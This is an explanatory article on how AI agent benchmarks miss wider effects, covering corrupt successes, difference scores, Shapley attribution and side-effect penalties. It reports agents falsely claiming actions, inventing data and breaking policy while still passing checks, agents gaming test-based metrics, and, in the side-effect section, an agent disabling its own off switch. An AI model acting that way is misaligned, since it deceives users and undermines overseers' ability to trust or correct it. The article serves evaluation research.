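# Judging AI agents by their effects on wider systems, and how such metrics get gamed

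## What agent benchmarks score and what they leave out

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools or acting on an environment. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. The model reads the situation, chooses an action such as running a command or sending a message, and uses the result to choose the next one. Researchers disagree about what separates an agent from a chatbot. The working definition in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 30 prominent products, requires a system to operate with little human oversight, break a high-level objective into smaller ones, change its surroundings directly (in practice, through write access to a computer), and handle instructions that leave details unspecified.

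Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored automatically. A benchmark result measures how often an agent finished its tasks, but it shows very little about how the agent affected others, such as the people who review its work, the websites it visits and the other traders in its market. Researchers have begun to measure these effects too, but they face the old problem that any metric used to reward behaviour also distorts it.

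### How a benchmark scores a run

In a benchmark run, the agent gets a task and a copy of an environment where it can do no lasting damage. It acts until it declares itself finished or hits a limit, and the record of everything it did is called its trajectory. Then a checker, usually a short program, inspects the end state and returns a pass or a fail. On SWE-bench, where agents fix real bugs reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, the checker runs unit tests, which each check one piece of the software's behaviour. On τ-bench, where agents handle customer service for a simulated airline or shop, it compares the final state of the database with a reference copy. Both benchmarks score what the agent left behind and not its trajectory, as Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*.

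The task score is the share of runs that pass. Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so some benchmarks add two variants: pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k only if all of them do. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 four times on each of τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-5 passed 79% of attempts, solved 92% of the tasks at least once, and solved 58% of them every time.

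### A coding agent in a shared project

Suppose a company runs a coding agent that sends patches to an open-source project, where a maintainer decides whether to accept each one. The goal is software that works and keeps getting better. No checker can measure that directly, so the company uses a measurable proxy and scores the agent on whether each patch passes the project's tests.

That score does not count the maintainer's time. Her hours are an externality, an effect, good or bad, on someone other than the agent and its user. The wider system, or ecosystem, is everything the agent's actions affect beyond its own task. In this case it consists of the maintainer, the other contributors, the code and everyone who relies on it. System value, written G, is a number for how well that whole system does. We will use the number of useful patches merged per week as G, though it is another proxy.

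An agent can get a perfect task score while lowering G, as these invented figures show. The maintainer has ten hours a week and spends half an hour on each patch, so she can review 20. Human contributors send 20, and she merges the 12 that are useful. Now the agent sends another 20. All of them pass the tests, so its task score is 100%, but only 6 are useful; the rest duplicate other work or make unneeded changes. The maintainer picks 20 of the 40 patches at random and lets the others lapse. She can expect to merge 9 useful patches instead of 12, so G falls by a quarter.

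The agent would have helped if 16 of its patches had been useful, because she could then have expected to merge 14. When review time is fixed, the agent helps only if its patches are useful more often than the ones they push out of the queue, which in this example were useful 60% of the time. No test suite measures how those two rates compare.

Passing the tests is a fair sign of a good patch when programmers write the patch for other reasons and run the tests afterwards. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. An agent trained to pass tests may learn to write useful patches, or it may learn an easier way to pass them.

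### Four levels of effect

The coding agent's effects appear at four levels, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- **The agent's own conduct.** Did it follow the project's rules, and does its description of the patch match the patch? The trajectory usually holds the answer.
- **The people who work with it.** The maintainer loses hours or gains them. The company's own programmers may lose their grip on code they no longer write. Measuring this means observing people, sometimes for months.
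- **The shared resource or market.** Here that is the review queue and the code, which belong to no single user. G is a measure at this level.
- **The whole population of agents.** If thousands of companies run agents built on the same few models, those agents may all make the same mistake in the same week. Studying one agent, however closely, will not reveal it.

The scheme builds on earlier ones. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposed three layers of evaluation: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. The idea came from safety engineering, where testing each component of a complex system separately had been found to miss failures that arise between components. In the paper's example of misinformation, a test of the model can show that it produces false statements, but whether anyone believes them depends on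 who reads them and in what setting, and whether public trust suffers depends on institutions such as fact-checkers. The four levels divide the systemic layer in two because one badly behaved agent can overload a review queue by itself, whereas a shared blind spot requires many agents.

Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they could find up to October 2023. Most tested capability, and evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare.

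### Passes that break the rules

Conduct is the level nearest to existing benchmarks, since the transcripts are already there for someone to read. Cao and colleagues had a language model read them. They ran three models from 2025 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks: GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Mistral-Large-3 from the French company Mistral. For each run the judge model received the transcript along with the written policy and the task's reference information. Six of its yes-or-no verdicts decided whether a success stood:

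- Did the agent's actions comply with the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly to the customer?
- Did it actually do what it claimed to have done?
- Did it report prices, dates and other data accurately?
- Did it respect what the customer asked for?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

The corrected score multiplies the benchmark's verdict U by all six answers,

$$U' = U \cdot I_1 \cdot I_2 \cdot I_3 \cdot I_4 \cdot I_5 \cdot I_6,$$

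where every factor is 0 or 1, so a single violation cancels the pass. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes fell away. GPT-5 lost about 27% of its successes in both domains, while Mistral-Large-3 lost 76% in retail and 78% in airline. In retail the order of the models changed as well: Mistral's model had beaten Kimi by 68% to 61% on plain success, and trailed it by 16% to 27% after the correction. No model managed four clean successes out of four on more than 24% of tasks.

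Cao and colleagues call these cases "corrupt success", a name that sounds worse than some of what it covers. The violations include forbidden actions and invented flight details, but a good share were misstatements of policy to the customer. The multiplication lowers the score as much for a clumsy description of a fare rule as for a refund the agent had no right to give. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three models being tested. When the researchers read all 131 flagged airline cases themselves, they confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, which suggests few false alarms but doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. A few cases came from faults in the benchmark. The simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent had no chance to carry it out. The finding covers only one kind of work and models that are no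 longer the newest, but it is still strong evidence that a check on the final database misses much of what happened earlier.

Sediqin and colleagues at the company Centific re-examined 84 recorded passes from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They kept a pass only if the benchmark's own grader reproduced it, the answer traced back to real computation or input, the agent made no serious false claim about its work, and five repeat runs landed in the same score band. Nineteen passes met all four conditions. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 42% of 180 passes did, and the rest usually failed because of instability. An unstable pass may reflect luck rather than misconduct, but a company choosing an agent would still want to know about it.

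### What evaluators choose to measure

The evidence is thinner beyond conduct. In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) compared 24 recent papers and standards documents and concluded that evaluation has moved past the final outcome, "but not far enough". Their examples of this shift include MultiAgentBench, which scores both task completion and how well agents collaborate and compete.

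For *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025), Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues searched arXiv and Google Scholar for papers from January 2023 to April 2025 that evaluated agents, screened 138, and kept 84. They recorded whether each paper contained at least one metric of each of four types. Technical metrics such as accuracy or speed appeared in 83% of the papers, and safety and governance metrics in 53%. Human-centred metrics (trust, ease of use, fit with existing work) and economic metrics each appeared in 30%. Only 15% combined technical and human-centred metrics, and 5% tracked any results over time.

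The broad pattern is believable, and a paper needed only one metric of a type to be counted as using that type. The exact figures need more care. The review reports technical metrics in 83% of the whole sample, but in 96% of academic publications and 87% of industry ones. Both groups can't be above the overall figure if together they make up the sample. The human-centred figures have the same problem. A larger gap for this report is that no category covers harm to outsiders, so the review doesn't show how many of the 84 papers looked for it. The "economic" category covers measures such as cost savings and return on investment, which are gains to the organisation deploying the agent.

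*Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025) proposes eleven metrics as a general standard, but they have the same gap. The team works at Writer, whose own agent product is one of the 30 in the index by Staufer and colleagues.

| Metric | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Goal Completion Rate | Successful tasks ÷ all tasks |
| Autonomy Index | 1 − (human interventions ÷ task steps) |
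| Decision Turnaround Time | Finishing time − starting time |
| Cognitive Efficiency Score | Text generated and tool calls made ÷ successful tasks (lower is better) |
| Tool Dexterity Index | Points for good and bad tool choices ÷ occasions to use a tool |
| Outcome Alignment Score | Average mark evaluators give the output |
| Collaboration Quality Index | Average mark for dealings with people or other agents |
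| Multi-Step Task Resilience | Tasks where the agent recovered from an error unaided ÷ multi-step tasks |
| Chain Robustness Score | Successful chains of three or more steps ÷ all such chains |
| Adaptability Delta | Performance after a few examples − performance with none |
| Business Impact Efficiency | Business value ÷ the agent's operating cost |

Most of these metrics measure a benefit to the firm that deploys the agent. Collaboration Quality comes closest to the second level, and none reaches the third or fourth. Suppose the coding agent's patches save the company $3,000 a week for $300 of computing, giving it a Business Impact Efficiency of 10. The maintainer now spends half of her ten hours on the agent's patches, which adds $300 at $60 an hour. Including her time in the cost cuts the figure to 5, and that still leaves out the useful human patches she never got to. The Autonomy Index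 counts a request for human approval as an intervention, so an agent that submits without asking scores higher than one that checks first.

AlShikh and colleagues tested the metrics on 3,000 simulated tasks, using data generated from performance levels they had assigned to each agent design. A "hybrid" design scored best on most of the metrics and completed 88.8% of its goals. The test shows that the formulas can be calculated, but it is no evidence that one design beats another or that the metrics track anything in a real firm. AlShikh and colleagues leave safety and ethics metrics to future work.

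### What developers disclose

Outsiders who want to measure wider effects depend partly on what developers publish, and developers have been publishing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average transparency score of the companies it covers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build products.) The areas where companies disclosed least included how people use the models after release and the impact of that use.

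*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest count of social-impact reporting. It covers 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 later sources, mostly from outside researchers. Annotators scored each for detail, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly), on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned labelling and moderation work.

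Part of that contrast comes from the method. The researchers found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so those studies could hardly score zero on it, whereas a release report scores zero on any subject it omits. But the method doesn't explain the low developer average, or the decline over time in reporting on environmental impact, which developers had shown they could do. One developer interviewed for the study said such evaluations tend to be run when they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics, or are required by regulation. Even this count doesn't reach the third and fourth levels, since it covers foundation models before deployment and excludes effects on society.

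Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety, evaluation and impact questions about each of the 30 agents in their index. They found none in 135 of the 240 cases. Nine agents had capability benchmark results, and 25 had no published internal safety results. Some of those developers may well test in private, and only four sent substantive corrections when invited to. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six agents identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only seven publish the stable identifiers that would let a site verify them. A site owner who wanted to know how agents affected her traffic would have trouble telling which visitors were agents.

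## Measuring contribution by comparing the system with and without the agent

When the coding agent joined the open-source project in the earlier example, the number of useful patches the maintainer could expect to merge each week fell from 12 to 9. The gap between those two numbers is the agent's difference score:

$$D = G(\text{with the agent}) - G(\text{without the agent}) = 9 - 12 = -3.$$

The state without the agent is the baseline, the alternative against which we judge its effect.

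The measure comes from work on a different problem, which was how to run large systems, such as communication networks and groups of satellites, with almost no central control. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer worked on this at NASA's Ames Research Center in the late 1990s. Each component would have its own program that learned to raise some score. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they asked which scores would make the whole system do well if the programs succeeded in raising them. They wanted to avoid the tragedy of the commons, in which everyone pursues a sensible reward and the group ends up worse off.

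### Two tests for an individual score

An agent's score is factored if, while the other agents' behaviour stays fixed, it rises only when G rises. Write $z_i$ for what agent $i$ does and $z_{-i}$ for what everyone else does. The score $g_i$ is factored if, for any two acts $z_i$ and $z_i'$,

$$g_i(z_i', z_{-i}) \ge g_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \iff G(z_i', z_{-i}) \ge G(z_i, z_{-i}).$$

The obvious score for a coding agent, the number of its own useful patches that the maintainer merges, fails this test. At 20 patches a week, 6 of them useful, the agent can expect 3 useful merges. If it doubles its output at the same quality, the queue grows to 60 patches. The maintainer still reviews 20, so she can expect to merge 4 useful patches from the agent and 4 from the human contributors. The agent's own count rises from 3 to 4, but G falls from 9 to 8 and the agent's difference score falls from −3 to −4.

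One score that passes is G itself. A designer can simply reward every agent with the system's total, and in a small group this works. In a project with a thousand contributors, though, the weekly total moves up and down by dozens of patches for reasons that have nothing to do with any one agent, and an agent that improved two of its patches would never find the effect. Hence the second test. A score is learnable to the extent that it depends on the agent's own acts and not on everyone else's:

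$$\text{learnability of } g_i = \frac{\text{change in } g_i \text{ when agent } i \text{ changes its behaviour}}{\text{change in } g_i \text{ when the others change theirs}}.$$

The difference score follows from trying to pass both tests at once. Start from G, which is factored, and subtract some quantity B that depends only on what the others do:

$$g_i = G(z_i, z_{-i}) - B(z_{-i}).$$

If agent $i$ changes its action, B stays the same, so $g_i$ changes by exactly as much as G does. Every score of this form is therefore factored, as Tumer and Wolpert note in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. The designer can then choose B to cancel as much of the noise from other agents as possible.

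They describe two choices for B. The "wonderful life" version, named after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him, sets B to the value of G with agent $i$'s act replaced by a fixed one, usually doing nothing. This is the difference score we have used so far. The "aristocrat" version sets B to the average of G over the acts the agent might have chosen, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the coding agent is equally likely to send 0, 20 or 40 patches. G is then 12, 9 or 8, with an average of 9.67. The three acts score 0, −3 and −4 on the wonderful-life version and +2.33, −0.67 and −1.67 on the aristocrat version, so their order and the gaps between them are the same. The aristocrat version usually cancels more of the noise from other agents, but it requires an estimate of what the agent might have done.

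"Without the agent" is ambiguous. Wolpert and Tumer calculate their second term by blanking out the agent's acts, leaving everyone else's unchanged, and working out G again. This makes the score easy to compute, because it doesn't require predicting how the others would have reacted. But actually removing the agent might give a different result, since human contributors might send more patches if the queue were shorter. The guarantee also requires that the agent can't influence B, and an agent that makes others depend on it can lower B.

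### The bar problem

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested these scores in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999), using a version of the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle about crowding that the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. Each week, 168 agents choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $x$ visitors is worth $x e^{-x/6}$, which is highest at six visitors and falls towards zero as the bar fills up. G is the sum of these values over the seven nights.

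There are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold in a week, so most of them will be in a crowd whichever night they choose. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and leaves the seventh overcrowded with the remaining 132.

The agents were simple learners. Each one kept an estimate of the reward for every night, adjusted the estimate for the night it had just attended, and favoured nights with high estimates while exploring less and less over time. Wolpert and colleagues compared three rewards:

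- **Equal shares:** the visitors on a night split that night's value evenly.
- **The total:** every agent receives G for the week.
- **Wonderful life:** every agent receives G minus what G would have been without its visit.

After 2,000 weeks of a typical run, the wonderful-life agents had found the best arrangement, with an average G of 13.05. Agents rewarded with the total had reached 6.01. Agents rewarded with equal shares had reached only 3.25, because they spread evenly over the week and overcrowded every night.

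Equal shares fail because an agent on the packed night receives almost nothing but can get 0.31 by becoming the seventh visitor on a good night. So agents keep moving until each night has about 24 visitors. Under the wonderful-life reward, the same move earns about −0.03, because a seventh visitor slightly lowers the night's value, while staying on the packed night has almost no effect. Equal shares add up to G, so any change that benefits every agent must also raise G. This doesn't prevent overcrowding, because agents change their behaviour one at a time, and a move can benefit the agent that makes it while hurting the group.

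Rewarding everyone with the total eventually reached the best arrangement, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the wonderful-life reward. In a variant where only one night had value, rewarding the total took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the wonderful-life reward. Wolpert and colleagues estimated that the wonderful-life reward was about 11 times as learnable as the total. Averages over 50 runs showed the same ordering of the three rewards.

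Tumer and Wolpert later tested the aristocrat version on a harder problem. Each of 100 to 1,000 faulty measuring devices had an agent that decided whether to include it, and together the agents tried to find a subset whose errors cancelled out. The aristocrat agents had the best average results over 1,000 runs after 200 steps, whatever the number of devices tested. With 1,000 devices, they beat a simple search by a factor of up to twenty. Adding devices helped the wonderful-life agents no more than it helped random choice.

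Both experiments are strong evidence that a score can be perfectly aligned with the system's goal and still be nearly useless to an agent that has to learn from it. They are weaker evidence about agents in the real world, because the researchers defined G with an exact formula and designed every agent in the system.

### Three coding agents and one reviewer

With several agents, there is more than one way to define a contribution. Suppose a reviewer can check 10 patches a week and draws them at random from the queue. Agents A and B each send 4 patches, 3 of them good. Agent C sends 12, 4 of them good. The reviewer merges every good patch she checks. G is the expected number of good patches merged, which depends on which agents take part.

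| Agents taking part | Patches sent | Good patches | Expected good merges (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C alone | 12 | 4 | 3.33 |
| A and B | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| A and C, or B and C | 16 | 7 | 4.375 |
| All three | 20 | 10 | 5 |

With all three agents working, half the patches in the queue are good, so the reviewer can expect 5 good merges. Without C, she has time to review every patch and merges 6. C's difference score is therefore 5 − 6 = −1, even though C has more merges than either of the other agents.

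| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own good patches merged | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Difference score | 0.625 | 0.625 | −1 |
| Shapley value | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.24 |

The last row needs explaining. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is an agent's marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the group could have formed. Three agents can join in six orders. In two of them C comes first and adds 3.33. In two more it joins after A or B alone and adds 4.375 − 3 = 1.375. In the last two it arrives when A and B are already there and takes 1 away. The average is

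$$\phi_C = \frac{2(3.33) + 2(1.375) + 2(-1)}{6} \approx 1.24.$$

For a group $N$ of $n$ agents, with $G(S)$ for the system value when only the agents in $S$ take part, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[G(S \cup \{i\}) - G(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the agents in $S$ arrive before $i$.

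The two measures disagree about C because its effect depends on how busy the reviewer already is. When C runs alone, the reviewer has time to spare, so C's good patches are a gain. When A and B are also running, C's patches mostly displace better ones. The difference score counts only the situation with all three agents, so it is the right measure for deciding whether to switch C off while the others keep running. The Shapley value averages over all the situations, including those without A and B. It suits dividing a joint result among the people or programs that produced it, when none has a better claim to have been there first.

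The Shapley value is attractive for dividing credit because its shares add up to the group's total, here 5, whereas the three difference scores add up to 0.25. Agents that play the same part also receive the same share, and an agent that never changes the result receives nothing. The Shapley value is the only division that meets these conditions and makes an agent's share in combined games equal the sum of its shares in each game.

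But the Shapley value isn't factored. If C sends nothing, its Shapley value is 0 and the reviewer merges 6 good patches. If C sends its 12, its Shapley value rises to 1.24 and the total drops to 5. A company that rewarded its agents by Shapley value would therefore reward C for making the project worse. This matters for proposals to use Shapley values as training rewards for teams of language models, such as *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper without experiments. Yang and colleagues argue that a negative value will identify an agent that lowers the system's performance, but C has a positive value even though it lowers performance.

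The difference score has a weakness here too, since in this small project it is noisier than the total, the opposite of the result in the bar. If B takes a week off, G falls from 5 to 4.375, while C's difference score jumps from −1 to +1.375. Wolpert and colleagues' argument for the score's learnability assumes that each agent is a small part of the system, but C sends more than half the patches.

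### Removing agents from language-model teams

Researchers who study teams of language-model agents usually call the difference score "leave-one-out". They run the team on a set of tasks, run it again without one agent, and subtract the second score from the first.

*Agent That Matters* applies this to MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company by giving language models roles such as product manager and engineer. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. The product manager contributed the most. It was a "veto player", meaning that the team achieved little without it. The quality assurance (QA) engineer had a negligible or negative effect. Leave-one-out was a reliable substitute for two measures that require more computation, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every possible subset of the other agents.

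In MetaGPT, the product manager writes the requirements from which the other roles work, so removing it affects every later step. A tester, meanwhile, has little to find when the whole task is to write one short function. Comparing the system with and without each role therefore doesn't show that software companies need product managers more than testers.

A larger study, *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), supports this caution. The researchers ran teams of GPT-5.4 agents on four benchmarks covering crafting puzzles, office work, document research and competitive programming. They organised the agents in four ways, from working independently to taking orders from a central orchestrator, and tested the effects of removing agents or changing them in several other ways. On the crafting puzzles, in teams with an orchestrator, removing agents concentrated the credit on the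 orchestrator. The credit spread much more evenly when the researchers kept every role and swapped only the model behind it. A team can therefore need the role an agent fills even if another model could fill it about as well.

They too found leave-one-out a reasonable substitute for the Shapley value. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how they changed the agents, and the Shapley value took 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) as leave-one-out. On WorkBench, the office benchmark, the correlation dropped to between 0.10 and 0.50. Two of the five agents there had the same role and the same tools. If either is removed, the other does its work, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, although removing both would make the system perform worse. The Shapley value gives them credit because it also includes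 smaller teams in which only one of them is present.

Leave-one-out can also show which agents to remove. On WorkBench, removing the agent whose earlier removal had helped most raised the success rate on new tasks by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%. On the document-research tasks, the same procedure made results worse, starting with the first removal.

*HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the amount of computation needed to calculate Shapley values in full. It uses a team of seven agents to trade shares. Three analyst agents study news, prices and company accounts; three more turn those analyses into an optimistic, a pessimistic and a neutral outlook; and a trader agent uses the outlooks to decide on trades. G is the Sharpe ratio, the return above a risk-free investment divided by how much returns fluctuate. Seven agents can form 128 groups, and running them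 all takes 448 calls to a language model.

The saving comes from the fixed order of work. A group without a trader, without an analyst, or with no outlook agent to connect them can't produce a decision, so Xia and colleagues set its value to zero and don't run it. That leaves 49 groups. They also store every output and reuse it. Each of the three analysts then runs once, each of the three outlook agents runs once for each of the 7 possible sets of analysts, and the trader runs once for each of the 49 groups:

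$$3 + (3 \times 7) + 49 = 73 \text{ calls},$$

a reduction of 83.7%. The resulting Shapley values matched the full calculation in every case they evaluated. The method relies on information flowing in one direction and on an agent giving the same output whenever it gets the same input, so it doesn't carry over to teams whose members talk back and forth.

A group without the trader cannot trade, so its value is set to zero. The trader's contribution to any group is therefore that group's entire result. In a week when every working version of the team loses money, the trader's Shapley value must be negative, even if the analysts were at fault.

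HiveMind uses the Shapley values to pick the agent with the lowest contribution and rewrite its instructions. Returns improved on all four shares tested, for example from 4.4% to 13.7% on Meta over the last three months of 2024. But the comparison was with a team whose instructions never changed, so it doesn't show that the Shapley values picked the right agent. Lu and colleagues tested this more directly by rewriting one agent's instructions per team. Choosing the agent by HiveMind's method led to an average success rate of 44.2%, compared with 48.0% for a version of leave-one-out that rewrites each agent's instructions instead of removing the agent. An agent whose removal would do little harm isn't necessarily the one with the most room to improve.

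### Someone has to choose G

Any flaw in G carries over to all of these scores. Wolpert and Tumer acknowledged that an economy has no built-in measure of its own success, and that an observer who declares gross domestic product to be the measure is imposing it from outside. In the bar problem, the best arrangement leaves 132 of the 168 agents in a bar so crowded that the night is worth nothing. This arrangement is best only because G adds up the value of the nights and ignores how that value is shared among the agents.

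Lu and colleagues' audit of MDTeamGPT, a team of language-model agents that discuss medical cases, shows how much the choice of outcome measure matters. They swapped the model behind one role at a time and measured the effect on diagnostic accuracy and on a test of medical ethics. The ranking of the agents nearly reversed between the two measures. Swapping the specialist's model lowered accuracy slightly and raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain of any role. Swapping the safety reviewer's model lowered both. Which agent contributes most therefore depends on what the team is for, and a hospital would care about both results.

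### Costs, and systems nobody can rerun

Leave-one-out needs one run of the full system and one more with each agent removed. The Shapley value needs a run for every possible group of agents, which means more than a million runs for 20 agents. Evaluators usually reduce this number by averaging over a random sample of the orders in which agents could join. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this to trace an extreme event in a simulation back through thousands of individual actions. When the agents are language models, removing one changes what all the later agents read, and their answers also vary from run to run, so a small difference score may be just noise.

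Instead of rerunning the system without an agent, evaluators can ask a language model to predict the result, but two studies found these predictions unreliable. Lu and colleagues checked them against real removals on the crafting puzzles and found 30% to 52% wrong, mostly because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed. A stronger model did no better. The MetaGPT study also found that imagined removals did not faithfully match real ones. Imagining the removal used more tokens than rerunning the system in that study, but far fewer in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

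In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) analyse a single finished run instead. A language model traces each part of the final answer back to the statements it came from, and the method calculates Shapley values from that map. For a team of three agents answering medical questions, this cut the number of calls by 85.7%, and its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.814 with the ranking from full reruns. But the method has a serious gap for judging effects on a wider system, because it records which agents supplied material for a result, and adding an agent can never remove existing support. As long as every part of the answer has a positive weight, no agent can receive a negative score, so the method would miss C's damage to the review queue.

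The hardest cases are open systems such as a public software project, a market or a social network, because no one can rerun them with one participant missing. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems*, note that published methods based on reruns have not gone beyond about a thousand agents. Their own method handled all 1,671,587 active users of the social network Bluesky over two weeks in April 2026. This works because G is an explicit formula built from each user's followers, posts and replies received, and a continuous relative of the Shapley value can quickly divide the result among users.

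Tang and colleagues then repeated the calculation on samples of 100 users drawn from the most visible 5%, as they think small studies tend to do. On one technology topic, the share of credit going to the most-followed 1% of users rose from 3.7% to 11.3% under one formula for G, and from 9.7% to 78.3% under another. Random samples of 100 mostly gave results close to the full one. This is a good reason to distrust conclusions drawn from a handful of prominent agents, though the size of the error depends heavily on the formula. Dividing up an index of activity also doesn't measure how Bluesky would have differed without some of those users, because the others might have changed how much they posted.

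The nearest substitute for that is an experiment that switches the agent off in randomly chosen weeks and compares them with the weeks when it is on. Even in the three-agent project, a single pair of weeks could easily hide the harm. The reviewer can expect 5 good merges with C and 6 without it, but by chance she gets 6 or more in about a third of the weeks when C is active. Results in real projects vary far more. Their weeks also aren't independent, since a patch merged while the agent was on is still in the code after someone switches it off.

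## Measuring side effects on the agent's surroundings

A difference score needs a number for how well the whole system is doing, and often nobody has one. The user may know only that the agent should do its job and leave everything else alone. An agent carrying a box across a room shouldn't break a vase in its path, but no designer can list in advance everything the agent shouldn't break. Researchers have tried to score side effects without such a list by measuring how many options an agent's actions close off, regardless of what anyone might want them for.

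Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the agent acts, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline. The function $d$ measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The formula for $d$ doesn't distinguish breaking a vase from breaking eggs for an omelette, since both are irreversible, so the task reward has to. The reward for making the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, whereas breaking the vase only saves a few steps.

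### Lost states and lost goals

Krakovna and colleagues' choice for $d$ is relative reachability. The reachability $R(x; y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ is 1 if the world is already in $y$ and 0 if there is no way to get there. When the outcome of every action is certain, it otherwise equals $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps on the shortest route and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set $S$, with gains counting as zero:

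$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\bigl(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\bigr).$$

Suppose an agent has to clear a file out of a folder, and can either archive it or delete it. It can move the file between the folder and the archive in one step, and can delete it from either place in one step, but it can't restore a deleted file. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the file's original place in the folder as the baseline, the figures are:

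| State to reach | Baseline | After archiving | After deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| File in the folder | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| File in the archive | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| File deleted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Penalty** | 0 | 0.033 | 0.633 |

If clearing the folder earns 1 and $\beta$ is 1, archiving scores 0.967 and deleting scores 0.367.

A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. But then every irreversible act would receive the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase could break a hundred more with no further penalty. With two files and no discounting, the simpler measure gives a penalty of 1 whether the agent deletes one file or both. Relative reachability gives 0.67 for one file and 0.89 for both, because the second deletion makes more states unreachable.

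Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies some auxiliary goals that the agent isn't trying to achieve. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect under goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now, with later rewards discounted. The penalty depends on how far the action changes these values compared with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

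$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

In the file example, one auxiliary goal could give a reward of 1 for every step the file is in the folder, and another could give 1 for every step it is deleted. With the same discount and $\lambda$ set to 1, the two goals are worth 10 and 8.1 if the agent does nothing. If it archives the file, they are worth 9.1 and 8.1, so the penalty is 0.9 ÷ 18.1, or about 0.05. If it deletes the file, they are worth 1 and 9, so the penalty is 9.9 ÷ 18.1, or about 0.55.

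The formula also penalises deletion for making the second goal easier. Turner and colleagues counted gains because a measure of losses alone would not penalise an agent for disabling its own off switch, which lets it pursue almost any goal better than if someone had shut it down. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising every change can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

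The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in a gridworld, a small simulated board where an agent moves one square at a time. They argue that damage such as a broken machine gets in the way of most goals, including the ones the designer forgot to write down. The method works less well for harms that leave the agent's own options intact. A useless patch wastes half an hour of the maintainer's time, but the agent can still do nearly everything it could before, so the penalty would probably be tiny.

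### Three baselines

The file example is simple because nothing in it changes unless the agent acts. When the surroundings also change on their own, the choice of baseline matters as much as the formula.

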